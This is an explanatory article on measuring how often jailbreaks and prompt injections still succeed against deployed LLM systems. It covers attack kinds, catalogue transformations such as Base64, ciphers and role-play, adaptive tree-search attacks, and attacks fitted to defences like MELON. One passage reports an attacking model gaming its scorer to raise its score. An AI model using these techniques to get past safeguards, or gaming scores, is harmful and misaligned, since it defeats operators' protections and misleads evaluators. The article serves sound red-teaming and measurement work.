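# Measuring how often attacks still succeed on deployed LLM systems

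## What residual attack success is and what the figure measures

Residual attack success is the share of attacks that still succeed against an AI system after its operators have put defences in place. The systems covered here run on large language models (LLMs), which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. They include chatbots, coding assistants and software agents that browse the web or send email. Developers train the models to refuse certain requests and surround them with filters and permission checks. Attackers look for inputs that get past these defences, and so do testers who imitate attackers, a practice known as red teaming. Testers usually publish the result as an attack success rate (ASR), which is the number of successes divided by the number of trials.

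Prompt injection is a large family of attacks, and there is good reason to expect some of them to keep succeeding. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that an LLM does not inherently separate instructions it should follow from data it should only process, because it receives both as text to continue. The article therefore treats prompt injection as a "residual risk" that system owners have to manage, since no product will remove it.

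Published figures for residual attack success vary widely, even for a single model. The trade outlet VentureBeat reported on the documentation Anthropic released in February 2026 for its model Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts to insert rogue instructions worked. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. These figures are compatible because they come from different tests.

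### The model and the deployed system

Users interact with a deployed system, which combines a model (the trained network alone) with a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), tools the model can call, documents it can read, and safeguards such as classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that different organisations often supply these parts, and that the application built around a model can add weaknesses the model did not have. For instance, a chatbot that retrieves web pages takes in text that strangers wrote.

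In Anthropic's tests of its browser extension, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with an older set of safeguards and 1.4% with an improved set. Anthropic also reports that a later model, Opus 5, handled harmful requests better when its system prompt included the safety instructions used on claude.ai, the company's consumer chatbot, than when it had no system prompt.

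A single figure for the whole system does not show which defence stopped which attacks. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) compared four artificial test systems with different defences. A filter that refused suspicious requests was enough to eliminate the jailbreak findings, while usage limits eliminated the findings of leaked sensitive information by cutting off long sequences of requests. Only the full set of defences stopped the system from taking actions beyond its remit. Rewording the attacks lowered the refusal filter's block rate on jailbreaks by 15 percentage points but did not affect the usage limits. The sizes of these effects may not carry over to commercial products, but an operator who knew only the aggregate score could not have predicted which defence would weaken.

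### Kinds of attack

Suppose a library runs a chatbot and has told it never to give away the ending of a novel.

| Term | Meaning | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | An input from the user meant to make a model give help it should refuse | A reader asks for the ending in the form of a bedtime story |
| Direct prompt injection | Instructions in the user's own message that try to override the operator's | A reader announces that the library has dropped its rule about endings |
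| Indirect prompt injection | Instructions hidden in content the system reads, which try to redirect it against its user | An online review contains a line telling chatbots to recommend only that book |
| Fixed attack | An attack written before the test and sent unchanged to every system | The same twenty rewordings go to every library's chatbot |
| Adaptive attack | An attack revised in the light of the target's replies or its known defences | After a refusal, the tester asks which characters appear in the last chapter |
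| Single-turn attack | An attack contained in one message | One message asks for the ending |
| Multi-turn attack | An attack spread over several messages of a conversation that the target remembers | A reader asks about chapter one, then chapter two, and carries on to the last |

Jailbreaks and direct injections overlap. NIST places both under direct prompting attacks, where the attacker is the system's main user. A reader who overrides the library's rule to hear the ending has carried out both a jailbreak and a direct injection. Indirect injection comes from a third party, and the user is often the victim. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve it for interview.

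The last four rows of the table describe how an attacker works, and they combine freely with the first three. For example, Crescendo, a published method described by NIST, is a multi-turn, adaptive jailbreak that opens with seemingly innocent messages and works towards the forbidden one. Adaptation can make a large difference. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that ready-made injections succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against agents hardened with a new defence, while attackers who kept rewriting their injections succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks that the researchers had picked as known weak spots.

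### The rate as a fraction

In symbols, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives the standard definition for a test that runs an attack once on each of $m$ forbidden requests:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} S_i$$

Here $S_i$ is 1 if the attack on request $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed. A success adds 1 to the sum whether the attacker used one query to the target or the whole query allowance. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) makes the allowance explicit in its Success@K measure, the share of cases in which at least one of the first $K$ attempts works.

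Behind either version lie five choices, and each can move the result while the model stays exactly as it was.

- The system configuration covers the model, its settings and everything around it, as in Anthropic's browser tests.
- The goals are the harmful results the attacker wants. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-read ten prompts that an earlier study had counted as forbidden political requests. Compliance would clearly have broken the provider's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable, so a model could score as breached for giving an answer that nobody had forbidden.
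- The attacks may be fixed or adaptive, strong or weak, numerous or all variations on one trick.
- The attack budget is the number of attempts allowed per goal. It accounts for the climb from 17.8% to 78.6% in the Opus 4.6 figures.
- The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues cite one jailbreak that scored 24% against Claude Haiku under a rule-based judge and 64% under a judge built on ChatGPT. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the two judges gave 40% and 36%, which reverses the ranking of the models.

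Kaur (2026) makes the same point in general terms in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, arguing that a harm rate depends on the procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling as well as the model. Kaur also warns against counting each message as a separate trial in the denominator. An expert who sends a hundred messages, shaping each by the reply to the last, has run one trial. A second trial would mean starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over.

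### One run, two rates

An invented example shows how much the denominator matters. A tester has 100 goals and makes five attempts at each, even when an early one succeeds, for a total of 500 attempts. Twelve attempts succeed, spread across six goals: four on one goal, three on another, two on a third, and one on each of the remaining three.

$$\text{per attempt: } \frac{12}{500} = 2.4\% \qquad\qquad \text{per goal, within five attempts: } \frac{6}{100} = 6\%$$

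Both figures are correct. The 2.4% is for an operator who wants to know how often a single attempt succeeds, and the 6% is for one worried about an attacker who will try five times and needs only one success. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* stops testing each goal after its first success. A tester who did the same here would have recorded six successes in 476 to 494 attempts, a per-attempt rate of about 1.2% or 1.3% for the same system.

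Real disclosures do not always let the reader tell these apart. Kaur examines the model card for Claude 2, an older model, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts produced a response worse than a reference refusal. Anthropic had drawn five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts rather than responses. Readers therefore cannot work out from the card how many individual responses were harmful, a number closer to what users would experience.

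The 1.4% browser figure for Opus 4.5 quoted earlier is a percentage of attacks. Anthropic gave its attacker 100 attempts in each test environment, so the share of environments where at least one attack succeeded could be considerably higher. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, separates the two rates and puts the per-attempt rate for browser hijacking at 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives a robustness score in which higher is better, so a reader has to invert it before comparing it with an ASR. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends that testers state what counts as a success and whether the rate counts responses or goals with at least one success. Those details would have settled the Claude 2 case.

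### The observed rate and the quantity it estimates

The 6% in the invented example is a fact about 100 particular goals on one occasion. Anyone who relies on it wants to know about goals that were not on the list. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a clinical trial, where doctors observe the survival of the patients who enrolled but want to know how the drug will do for patients in general. The observed ASR is an estimate, and the quantity it estimates is a probability over a wider population of attacks. To say which population, they define a threat model with three parts:

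- a success criterion $s$, which says exactly which responses to which requests count as undesirable;
- a distribution of goals $\mathcal{D}$, which says what attackers want and how often they want each thing;
- conditions $\mathcal{C}$, which fix the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

The target quantity is the attack success probability, $\alpha$. With one attempt per goal, $\alpha$ is the probability that a goal drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, pursued under $\mathcal{C}$, yields a response that meets $s$. With a budget of $k$ attempts, $\alpha$ becomes the probability that at least one of the $k$ succeeds, so allowing more attempts changes the quantity being measured rather than making the measurement more accurate.

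Testers have no direct access to $s$ or $\mathcal{D}$, so they use a list of goals in place of the distribution, and that list may be a poor sample of it. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how well the test prompts match what attackers ask for. Either way, as Kaur points out, without some assumption linking the test goals to the real ones, even a test in which every attack fails puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in use.

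A judge stands in for the success criterion, and judges make mistakes. If the judge catches a fraction TPR of the true successes and wrongly flags a fraction FPR of the failures, then for single attempts the expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

The second term is especially troublesome for well-defended systems. If the true rate is 1%, and the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures, the expected ASR is 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the recorded successes are false alarms. Running more trials would reduce the random error but not this one.

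Measuring a rate precisely does not make up for a badly chosen criterion. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as a safety failure. A tester could measure the rate of such responses almost perfectly and learn nothing about safety. Comparing two systems also requires that both rates estimate comparable quantities.

### Who uses the figure

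Developers use the figure to find weaknesses and to check whether a repair worked. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained to find vulnerabilities so that the company could fix them before wider release. A high success rate is useful for this purpose because each successful attack shows developers a weakness to fix.

Deployers, the organisations that build products on a model or run it themselves, have to decide whether to use it and what it can access. David C advises that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit an LLM. A company that hosts an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, may be running it without the safeguards a vendor would add. If so, the relevant figure is the one for the model without safeguards.

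Some figures come from independent evaluators rather than the seller. According to iAfrica's December 2026 report *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the security company Gray Swan tested prompt injection with up to 15 attacks. Attack success rates ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

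According to Kaur, regulators have begun to treat such evaluations as the main empirical basis for oversight decisions. But NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could achieve, and that a result describes a system only at the time of the test.

After settling the five choices, a tester starts with a fixed catalogue of single-turn attacks, which takes few resources to run and is easy to repeat. The tester then adds attackers who adapt over several turns, along with rules for counting their repeated attempts. If the system reads documents or uses tools, attacks through those channels need a separate test. The tester then needs to decide which recorded responses were successes before putting an interval around the success rate, comparing the rate with another system's and writing up the result.

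## Running a fixed catalogue of single-turn attacks

A tester who runs a fixed catalogue sends the same list of attack prompts to every system, each in a new conversation, and scores the first reply to each. The resulting figures are easy to misread because the prompts don't adapt to the target's replies and stay the same even after its developers have had time to study them.

### Building and running a catalogue

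The tester begins with goals written as plain requests. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) used 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and breaches of privacy. They first tried candidate requests on several systems, and human reviewers then checked that each one could be reworded as an attack.

The tester then applies a set of transformations to every request. The common kinds are easy to describe in general terms:

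- An encoding rewrites the request in a form that a model can decode but a filter may miss, such as a letter-substitution cipher.
- Splitting breaks the request into fragments and asks the model to put them together.
- A role-play template places the request in a story where the model plays a character without its usual rules.
- A document frame asks for the same content in the form of, say, an encyclopaedia article.
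- Few-shot priming puts examples of compliant answers in front of the request.

Most of these attacks work the same way for any request, so a short program can apply them to thousands of requests. For example, applying twelve transformations to each of 264 requests gives 3,168 prompts.

In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) treat a catalogue as a set of pairs, each consisting of a goal and an attack prompt made from it. The judge compares the model's reply with the goal rather than the prompt, because the prompt may hide the goal in a cipher or a piece of fiction. However, the denominator of the attack success rate is the number of prompts, so a goal that appears under twelve transformations counts twelve times. This matters when comparing a catalogue with another kind of attack.

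The tester records the model version, system prompt, safeguards and sampling settings, and keeps them constant during the run. Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so one reply per prompt is only one sample, and a prompt that failed once might work on a second try. Empty replies and network errors need their own column in the log, because a carelessly written script will count a timeout as a successful defence.

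It also helps to send every request in its plain form. Maple and colleagues did this with eight open-weight systems and defined a Resilience Gap, the fall in the rate of acceptable replies once the attacks begin:

$$\text{Resilience Gap} = \text{NVR}_{\text{baseline}} - \text{NVR}_{\text{attack}}$$

Across all eight systems, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The 18.65% alone would overstate the effect of the attacks, because the systems gave unsafe replies more than half that often without them.

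Three of the five larger systems had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe replies to attacks than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that the systems may be robust, that they may have failed to understand the transformed prompts, or that the judge may have scored the two conditions differently. A system may also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it contains. A tester can check for this by putting harmless requests through the same transformations and counting the refusals.

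Transformations can interfere with scoring as well as get past the model. Maple and colleagues ran twelve attacks but reported only eleven because of a limitation in their automated evaluator.

### From AdvBench to withheld catalogues

The early catalogues were public. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues released AdvBench, a shared list of about 500 harmful instructions. HarmBench, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues released in 2024, also standardised the scoring so that researchers could compare many attacks on many models. Its standard set has 200 goals in seven categories, and later projects, including one by Zhang and colleagues, have used those goals as a starting point.

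Publishing the list of attacks lets outsiders check a result, but it also lets developers train their models on those attacks. MLCommons, the consortium behind the 2026 benchmark, withholds its attack prompts, templates and code, partly to prevent such training and partly to avoid giving the public working attacks. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can review the evidence under controlled conditions, but everyone else has to trust that the catalogue is good.

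### The AI4I study

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco, head of the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), ran a fixed catalogue alongside more flexible attacks on the same goals. Franco tested three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1, through an interface that returned only text, as an outside attacker would. The goals were 7,826 harmful intents in ten categories and 55 subcategories. Subcategories ranged from 28 to 599 intents, so the larger ones carry more weight in the overall rates.

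Franco used four families of attack, each named after a published method:

- **h4rm3l** is the fixed catalogue. Six transformations (Base64 encoding, a character cipher, splitting, few-shot priming, role-play and an encyclopaedia frame) each produced one prompt per intent.
- **PAP** is persuasion. An attacking model rewrites the intent once, using a device such as an appeal to authority, and gets no feedback from the target.
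- **PAIR** is iterative refinement. The attacking model reads the target's refusal and rewrites the prompt, for up to 12 rounds in eight parallel streams.
- **TAP** is tree search. The attacking model grows a tree of candidate prompts and prunes the weak branches. Franco set it to three levels, with at most four branches kept and three new prompts from each.

An attempt counted as a success when at least four of five judge models called the reply harmful.

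| Attack family | One attempt | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (tree search) | One search on one intent | 667 of 7,826 (8.52%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.02%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.75%) |
| PAIR (refinement) | One refinement run on one intent | 333 of 4,346 (7.66%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.70%) | Not run |
| PAP (persuasion) | One rewritten prompt | 235 of 7,826 (3.00%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.42%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.63%) |
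| h4rm3l (six fixed transformations) | One transformed prompt | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | Not run |

On Opus 4.8, tree search appears to succeed 50 times as often as the fixed transformations, but most of that ratio comes from the different denominators. A tree-search attempt is a whole search on one intent, and it counts as a success if any prompt in the tree works. In the catalogue, each prompt counts as a separate attempt, and there are six per intent. A like-for-like comparison would count the intents on which at least one of the six transformations succeeded.

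The published counts give only a range for the number of intents on which at least one attack succeeded. Of the 7,826 intents, that number is between 14, if the 80 successes were concentrated at up to six per intent, and 80, if each success fell on a different intent.

$$\text{per prompt: } \frac{80}{46{,}956} = 0.17\% \qquad\qquad \text{per intent: at most } \frac{80}{7{,}826} = 1.02\%$$

Tree search succeeded on 667 intents on Opus 4.8, so its advantage is at least about 8 times (667 against 80). For Fable 5, the same correction lowers the ratio from an apparent 139 to a minimum of 23. Both ratios could be considerably higher if the successes overlapped, and Franco could calculate the true ratios from the logs.

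Even the corrected comparison does not equalise effort. A tree with these settings that grows from a single starting point can send about two dozen prompts per intent, against the catalogue's six. Extra tries probably explain only part of the difference, since Franco found that successful searches tended to succeed early. About half of the successes against Fable 5 came at the first step. (The step-by-step counts total 477 successes where the main table has 393, so that share is only a rough guide.)

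The persuasion results suggest another explanation. PAP uses one prompt per intent and doesn't use the target's reply, yet it succeeded on 235 intents against Opus 4.8, nearly three times the maximum possible total for all six fixed transformations combined. The main difference between its prompts and the catalogue's is that a language model wrote each one for a particular request. A tester could save those prompts and send them to the next model as a fixed catalogue. Against Fable 5.1, PAP came within about a percentage point of tree search, although Franco used a newer attacking model in that round.

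Franco concludes that obfuscation alone is no longer a viable attack on frontier models. The evidence is good for the six transformations tested. But the roughly 47,000 attempts per model apply only those six to a wide range of harmful goals. They don't show that fixed single-turn attacks in general have stopped working, and the persuasion figures are evidence against that.

The study has other limits. Its single author used a testing tool that his own laboratory develops, and the paper reports no replication by an outside group. The judges are AI models. Human reviewers audited a sample of the fixed-transformation results, but nobody has audited the other families at scale. The judges saw only replies that a faster automatic scorer had already flagged, so the count omits any success the scorer missed.

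The PAIR runs also reached only 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5, where a software fault stopped the campaign midway. Fable 5 returned an empty reply to nearly 44% of the persuasion and tree-search prompts, and all of those count as failed attacks. Franco did not model the system prompts, output filters or monitoring of a production service, so the figures describe the models more than any deployed product.

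### The static test in the GPT-6 Astra system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from another kind of fixed catalogue, in which attacker models, rather than templates, generated the prompts. OpenAI instructed the attackers, including GPT-Red, to jailbreak earlier GPT models, then sent the same prompts to several models with the production safeguards switched off. The card gives the share of attacks that each model refused, so the attack success rate is 100% minus that figure.

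| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | Astra refused (95% interval) | Attacks that succeeded on Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% (95.6–98.7) | 2.7% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% (96.8–99.5) | 1.8% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% (92.5–96.8) | 5.3% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% (96.9–99.5) | 1.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% (88.4–94.4) | 8.5% |

The differences are far too large to be sampling noise, but they partly result from how the test was made, because the attackers were looking for prompts that worked against the older models.

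Choosing prompts because they broke one model can bias a comparison against that model. Suppose models A and B are equally robust, and out of 1,000 candidate prompts, 100 break A and 100 break B, including 30 that break both. If a tester attacks A and keeps the 100 prompts that worked, A will fail on all of them and B on only 30, so B will appear more than three times as robust. If the tester had attacked B instead, A would have appeared more robust by the same margin.

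The selection in OpenAI's test was less extreme than this, since GPT-5.6 Sol refused more than half of the cybersecurity prompts, but the bias runs in the same direction. OpenAI acknowledges this in the card, explaining that the older models' low scores are expected on prompts designed to jailbreak them. Two days earlier, OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* (2026) quoted the cybersecurity figures of 91.5% and 59% without that explanation.

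Astra had a further advantage because some of the attackers that wrote the test prompts had also generated data for its training. OpenAI therefore took half of the prompts in each category from a held-out attacker whose output was not used in training. This sensible precaution makes the high scores harder to dismiss as memorisation. It does not address the selection, because the held-out attacker also targeted earlier models.

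The card also pools the two halves. An 8.5% success rate in cybersecurity could mean that familiar and held-out attacks each worked 8.5% of the time. It could equally mean that familiar attacks never worked and held-out ones worked 17% of the time. The difference matters to someone worried about attacks that OpenAI has not seen, and separate figures would show which case is true.

The table is good evidence that Astra resists many attacks that used to work on OpenAI's models. The intervals around Astra's scores account for chance in which prompts ended up in the set, but not for attacks aimed at Astra specifically. The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol would probably be smaller if the same attackers had spent equal effort on each model.

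### What catalogues do well

The clearest use is regression testing, in which a developer reruns old attacks after every change to check that earlier fixes still work. A model update can undo a fix, and a fixed list is ideal for catching this because any change in the result must come from the system, the judge or chance. OpenAI reran its collection of past jailbreaks against Astra with cyber and biological safeguards in place and found no material regressions.

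A fixed catalogue is also cheap to run, because each prompt needs only one reply and no attacking model has to generate the next attempt. Franco gave up on running PAIR against Fable 5.1 because it was too expensive. An operator with a modest budget can rerun a catalogue whenever the vendor updates the model or someone edits the system prompt.

Catalogues also find known weaknesses that developers have not fixed. In the MLCommons tests, the three systems with 31 billion parameters or fewer had an average Resilience Gap of about 21 points, nearly three times the overall figure, though three systems are too few for a firm conclusion about size. Role-play attacks, template attacks and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format were among the most successful. A company about to deploy a small open model would want to find such weaknesses before launch, and a catalogue can find them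 without a sophisticated attacker.

The attacks in a catalogue are already in circulation and require no skill to send, so a high success rate is strong evidence of a problem. A low rate is much weaker evidence of safety.

### How catalogues age

Developers rightly train on known attacks. OpenAI says one class of prompt injection, which imitates the model's own reasoning, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Between the two releases, the company had been training on attacks from its automated attackers. Academic researchers do something similar with public lists of attacks. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a training method that uses a fixed pool of attacks, made by pairing each of HarmBench's 200 goals with a ready-made role-play jailbreak. When too many of these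 jailbreaks failed on the undefended models, the researchers generated replacements until more than 90% of the training goals had one that worked.

A model trained this way may become more robust in general, or it may mainly learn to recognise the training prompts and similar ones. Testers can't tell which has happened from its score on a HarmBench role-play catalogue. This is especially hard for outside testers, who rarely know which lists a developer has used in training.

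As training catches up, the catalogue saturates, meaning that scores approach the ceiling and no longer separate a good system from a better one. OpenAI has dropped two of its older prompt-injection tests for this reason. A model that scores near the ceiling on one set of prompts can still fail on a new set. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Two months later the same model refused as few as 5.8% of the jailbreaks in the Astra card's static test. These results are compatible because injections and jailbreaks are different attacks, but someone who had seen only the July figure would have had little reason to expect the September one.

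A more basic weakness is that a fixed catalogue cannot adapt to the defence. If an operator adds a filter that blocks Base64 text, all of the catalogue's Base64 prompts fail and the measured success rate drops. A real attacker would switch to another encoding or stop using encodings. When researchers tailored their attacks to 12 published defences, most of the defences failed, including ones that had looked strong against fixed prompts.

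OpenAI's own testing of Astra's safeguards shows the same limit. Neither old cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations on them produced any qualifying exploits on the benchmark OpenAI chose. Automated searches for new techniques then found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, which OpenAI later addressed. Outsiders would have had a harder time finding these, because the searches had access to the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. Still, testing only the old jailbreaks and their variations would have missed them.

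### Renewing a catalogue

Zhang and colleagues propose a way to rebuild a catalogue without writing every prompt by hand. They start with HarmBench's 200 goals and run existing attack methods against a few development models to produce a large pool of candidate prompts. They score each prompt by the number of development models it breaks, select a subset and freeze it. They then send the selected prompts to separate evaluation models that were not used to build the test.

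Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were enough for the development stage. The best selection averaged an 81.8% success rate across ten evaluation models, compared with 18.4% for HarmBench's own prompts. When new attacks appear, the tester can add them to the pool and rerun the procedure.

This design avoids much of the unfairness in the Astra comparison because the attacks aren't tailored to either of the systems being compared. To preserve this, a tester has to exclude close relatives of the evaluation models from the development group. If one vendor's older model helps to select the prompts, that vendor's evaluated model will look worse relative to the others.

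The rule for selecting prompts also affects coverage and how well the catalogue distinguishes models. Choosing the prompts that broke the most development models gave the 81.8% success rate but left 45 of the 200 goals without a prompt. Choosing the best prompts for each goal covered all 200 and succeeded 73.3% of the time. It also distinguished models better, with non-overlapping 95% intervals for 84.4% of model pairs, compared with 71.1% under the first rule. The second catalogue is therefore more useful for choosing between systems, despite its lower success rate.

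Neither percentage estimates how often attackers succeed in practice. Zhang and colleagues found that prompts chosen at random from the same pool succeeded 53.1% of the time, so the choice of prompts alone changed the average success rate by almost 29 points.

Renewing the catalogue works best when the tester holds back whole families of attack. Splitting the prompts at random is not enough, because a developer who trains on one prompt has largely seen any other built on the same role-play template. The tester should let developers see some families, such as encodings and role-play, reserve others, such as persuasion, for the test, and report the two groups separately. A low success rate on the familiar families and a high one on the reserved families would suggest that training had taught the system to resist particular kinds of attack rather than attacks in general.

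A reserved family loses its value once a developer uses it to repair a system or someone publishes the prompts. It can then move into the regression set, and a new family can replace it. For at least one release, the tester should run both the old and new catalogues on the same version of the system. Otherwise, readers of the published figures can't tell whether a jump in the success rate came from the new prompts or from a weaker system.

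## Testing attackers who adapt over several turns

When a test uses a fixed catalogue of attacks, each attempt ends after one reply. A person who wants a forbidden answer can read the refusal and try something else, and adaptive tests allow this. Researchers often call these tests "multi-turn", but they use the word for three different activities, and a published success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which of them the attacker could use.

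### Revision, conversation and repetition

The library chatbot that must not reveal the ending of a novel can illustrate all three.

- **Revision:** The reader asks for the ending, gets a refusal, opens a new chat and asks in different words. The reader learns from each reply, but the chatbot starts afresh every time. The tree search that Franco ran on Claude models belongs here.
- **Conversation:** The reader stays in one chat and works from the first chapter towards the last. The chatbot's earlier answers remain part of its input, so each new request can look like a natural continuation.
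- **Repetition:** The reader sends the same request, or twenty variants prepared in advance, in twenty new chats. Neither side learns anything, and the reader is counting on one of the replies turning out differently.

Only conversation is strictly multi-turn, though an attacker can combine it with the other two. Even specialists mix up the three. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences by repeatedly revising a single input. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a report on Cisco's tests of real conversations, cites that work as evidence about multi-turn attacks.

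### How an adaptive test runs

An adaptive test needs an attacker, a target, a scorer, a turn limit and a stopping rule. The attacker is usually a language model, though some testers hire people. A typical automated conversation runs like this:

1. The tester gives the attacker a goal and sometimes a description of the defences.
2. The attacker writes a message and sends it to the target.
3. The scorer compares the reply with the goal and gives it a score, for example from 1 to 10.
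4. The attacker reads the reply and the score, then writes its next message.
5. The loop stops when the scorer records a success or the attacker reaches the turn limit.

To test revision instead, the tester clears the target's memory before each new message and leaves the rest alone.

The scorer both guides the attacker and decides whether it has succeeded, but separating those jobs is safer because an attacker that optimises for a score may find ways to raise it that have little to do with harm. In one of the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model found that repeating a phrase many times made the target more likely to echo it. This raised the score but revealed almost nothing about the defence. The researchers checked their attacks by hand to rule out such cases. A tester without time for that can at least leave the final decision to a second judge whose scores the attacker never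 sees.

The tester also has to count every message the target receives. TEMPEST, a published attack method, explores several conversations at once, drops those that score badly and continues the others. Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, ran it against ten models. The targets answered 31,208 queries in all, but the saved conversations contained only 7,247 messages to them, so counting only the saved conversations would miss more than three quarters of the attacker's queries.

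When an attack is spread over a conversation, the whole conversation counts as one trial. In its simulated mental-health conversations with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI instead reports the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. This is a reasonable way to track general behaviour, but a model that gave one harmful answer out of eight would score 87.5% even if that answer was the one the attacker wanted.

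Finally, the turn limit affects the rate. If many successes arrive on the last permitted turn, a higher limit would probably find more.

### Attacks fitted to a defence

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences of four kinds: extra instructions in the prompt, training on known attacks, separate filter models, and checks that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Most of the defences' developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

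The researchers used their knowledge of how each defence worked to guide the search for attacks. They picked the attack method they thought most likely to work and adjusted the scoring to suit the defence. In some tests they also gave the attacking model a description of the defence from the original paper. When they attacked filters, they gave the attacker the filter's confidence score, which showed whether a new version had come closer to getting through. An outsider would usually see only whether the system had blocked the request.

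An attack on a defence called MELON shows that attacks can succeed more often when the attacker knows how the defence works. MELON runs an agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise the text the agent has read. If both runs lead to the same action, such as sending an email, MELON flags the text as containing a hidden instruction. An automated search that used no information about MELON still succeeded 76% of the time against one model. When the search used full details of MELON, it found instructions that took effect only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

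The attacks took a lot of effort by academic standards, but a company or a well-funded attacker could manage them. One method trained an attacking model over 32 sessions of five tries each, or 160 tries per test case. Another searched for attacks by having a language model repeatedly rewrite the most promising ones, using up to 800 queries per test case. When this search succeeded, the median number of queries to the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence.

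The table compares this search with a single fixed template on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether hidden instructions can redirect an agent doing office tasks.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed template | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
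| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (second run) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

A fixed test can miss weaknesses that an adaptive search finds. The template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the search succeeded in about half to four fifths of cases. However, the template had one try per case and the search had up to 800, so the difference combines the benefit of adapting with the benefit of trying more often. The MELON comparison is better evidence for the effect of adapting alone, because the main change was what the attacker knew.

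The paper's title refers to the attacker's advantage of seeing the defence first. The results support this for the defences tested, but they don't show that every defence must fail. PIGuard resisted attacks somewhat better than the other filters, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, down from 74% without it. The researchers left out designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads untrusted content, because the attacks could not work against them in most of the chosen scenarios.

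People did better than the automated search. More than 500 contestants, competing for $20,000 in prizes, beat all 40 challenges. On 29 scenarios that both groups attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the contestants collectively in 100%. Some of that advantage came from having hundreds of contestants against a single run of the search. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

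### Evidence from real conversations

The best-known early evidence on multi-turn attacks comes from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024). Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced red-teamers to attack four defences built on a small Llama 3 model, using 240 goals from HarmBench. Up to three people worked independently on each goal through an ordinary chat window, for at most 30 minutes each. Human reviewers and an AI judge then checked the results.

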